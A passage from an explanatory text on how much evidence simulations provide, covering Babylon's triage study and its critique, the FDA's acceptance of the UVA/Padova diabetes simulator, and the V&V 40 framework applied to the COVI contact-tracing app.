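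Babylon also compared the software with seven doctors. Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018) describe the test in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors for the purpose of triage and diagnosis*. Doctors wrote 100 imaginary cases, and other doctors played the patients. The company reported 80% accuracy for the software and 64–94% for the seven doctors, and presented this as performance on a par with doctors.

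In *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (*The Lancet*, 2018), Fraser, Coiera and Wong pointed out that doctors had entered the information in the study, although the software was meant for patients. The researchers had not tested for statistical significance, and one doctor's poor performance had skewed the comparison in the software's favour. Fraser and colleagues concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that the software would do better than doctors in a realistic situation, and that the software might do much worse.

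The sample was also small. Even if all 100 cases counted towards the 80% score, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 71% to 87%. More cases would have narrowed the interval but not solved the problem of who played the patients. The later chatbot trial with 1,298 British adults shows how serious that problem can be.

Written cases were a reasonable way to find faults before testing the software on patients, and the paper called for larger studies in real settings. The company was wrong to use the result to compare its product with practising doctors, because the test measured only how the software handled tidy descriptions from people with medical training.

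### The diabetes simulator that replaced animal trials

Simulated patients can be enough for some regulatory decisions. In January 2008 the FDA accepted UVA/Padova, a simulator of type 1 diabetes from the universities of Virginia and Padua, as a substitute for animal trials of insulin-control software. This software reads a glucose sensor and sets how much insulin a pump delivers. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes how the FDA allowed a human trial to begin a few months later based on simulated tests alone.

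The simulator contains 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Equations describe how each patient's body absorbs a meal, produces and uses glucose, and responds to insulin. The patients differ in characteristics such as body weight and insulin sensitivity. To test a controller, a researcher gives the virtual patients meals, adds realistic sensor errors, and checks whether the controller keeps their glucose within a safe range. A controller that causes dangerously low glucose in some of them needs correction before anyone tries it on a person.

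The FDA could accept the simulator for several reasons. Its equations are based on detailed measurements, including a study that tracked glucose through the bodies of 204 people after a meal. Those people did not have diabetes, so the developers had to adapt the model and compare its output with data from diabetic patients. The virtual patients also vary in ways that matter for safety, whereas a few laboratory animals cannot represent the range of human responses to insulin. Most importantly, the FDA accepted the simulator only for deciding whether a controller was safe enough to test on people under medical supervision. If the simulator had missed a problem, trial staff could have intervened.

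The simulator's acceptance did not cover claims that a controller improves patients' health. It also did not establish that the simulator could predict what happens during exercise, illness or stress, or when a patient forgets to report a meal. The virtual patients are grouped by age and not by ethnicity or income, so they cannot show whether a device works equally well in different communities. The developers have revised the simulator since 2008, for example to better represent the body's response to low glucose and to let insulin sensitivity change during the day.

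The simulator had helped researchers reach trials with real people sooner, but the trials provided the evidence of benefit that a manufacturer could cite. In one, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to an automated insulin system or to a pump and sensor without automatic control. Over six months, the share of time that glucose stayed in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system and remained at 59% in the other group.

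Simulating an epidemic, as COVI did, is harder than simulating glucose levels. Researchers can measure in a laboratory how food and insulin affect glucose, but an epidemic also depends on how people meet, what they believe and whether they can afford to stay at home. The COVI team also used its simulator to estimate the size of a public health benefit, with no later trial to correct the estimate.

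### Matching the evidence to the decision

Engineers have a formal method for deciding how much evidence a simulation needs. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published it in 2018 as V&V 40 (short for "verification and validation"), a standard for computational models of medical devices. The FDA's November 2023 guidance on the credibility of such models takes much the same approach.

The developer starts with the question of interest, which is the decision that someone has to make. The context of use then specifies what the model will contribute to that decision, including the people and conditions it has to represent and any other evidence that will be available. V&V 40 assesses the model's risk from two things:

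- Model influence is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence.
- Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could cause.

The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence has to be. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation compares its output with reality, and uncertainty analysis measures how much the output could change if the inputs are wrong. The developer must also show that the validation is relevant to the context of use. A good match with hospital admissions in Montreal, for example, is weak support for predictions about a remote settlement in another province. The developer should set targets for all of these checks before running them.

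The FDA's guidance covers models based on physical or biological mechanisms, not stand-alone machine-learning models, and it wouldn't have applied to a Canadian app. Its reasoning is still useful for COVI because COVI's simulator follows stated rules, although its predictor is a neural network. The table applies the method to two decisions that Canada could have faced.

| Step | Should we try COVI with a few thousand volunteers? | Should we launch COVI nationally to reduce infections? |
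|---|---|---|
| Context of use | Rank COVI against ordinary tracing before a pilot | Predict the benefit across Canada, including in each community |
| Model influence | Moderate, because the pilot will provide further evidence | High, because there is no other evidence of benefit |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | Limited, if volunteers can still get tests and ordinary advice | Serious, with missed infections, needless quarantine and false reassurance |
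| Model risk | Low to moderate | High |
| Was the 2020 evidence enough? | Probably, after privacy and safety checks | No |

The simulations were good enough to justify a pilot. The ranking of the tracing methods held up when Gupta and colleagues changed two important assumptions, the simulated epidemic broadly resembled Quebec's, and outsiders could inspect the code. A pilot would also have provided the missing information about user behavior.

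Before a national launch, the team would also have needed to compare the simulator with data from other regions and with data it had not used for calibration, and to measure how people in different communities responded to the advice. It would have needed two checks described earlier as well: infection tests on a random sample of users, and runs in simulators written by other teams. Even then, only a comparison between people or areas with and without the app could have measured the benefit.

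This standard may seem too strict in an emergency, when delay also causes deaths. A government can reasonably launch an app on weaker evidence if the likely harm is small and it can withdraw the app quickly. It should still tell the public that the benefit is uncertain, because urgency doesn't make the evidence stronger. It could also introduce the app in different areas at different times, in random order, to measure the benefit during the launch.

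### What the developer may say

The wording of a claim should tell readers what kind of evidence supports it. These examples use invented figures, except for the first.

| Evidence | Wording it permits | Wording it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the developer's own simulator | "In a simulation of 3,000 people with 60% adoption, the app had a 31% advantage in R over no tracing." | "The app reduces infections by 31%." |
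| Runs of simulators written by several independent teams | "The app did better than ordinary tracing in all three simulators." | "The app does better than ordinary tracing in practice." |
| Predictions tested on held-out real data | "Users with high predicted risk were three times as likely to test positive." | "The app protects its users." |
| A pilot with real users | "In a pilot with 2,000 volunteers, 60% of those advised to stay at home did so." | "Most people will follow the advice." |
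| Comparison of areas with high and low use | "Areas where more people used the app had 10% fewer cases, after adjustment for known differences." | "The app caused a 10% fall in cases." |
| Randomised trial | "Offering the app reduced infections by 10% among the people studied (95% confidence interval 4–16%)." | "The app will reduce infections by 10% everywhere." |

At every level, a developer can make a claim about a community only if the evidence includes enough of its members. A trial with 5,000 participants, of whom 12 live in remote settlements, doesn't support a claim about remote settlements. The sentence that gives the result also has to give its conditions, because a headline or press release may repeat only that sentence. For COVI, an accurate sentence would be: "In simulations based on Montreal, with 60% of people using the app, COVI slowed the epidemic more than ordinary tracing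 did, but nobody has tested it with real users."
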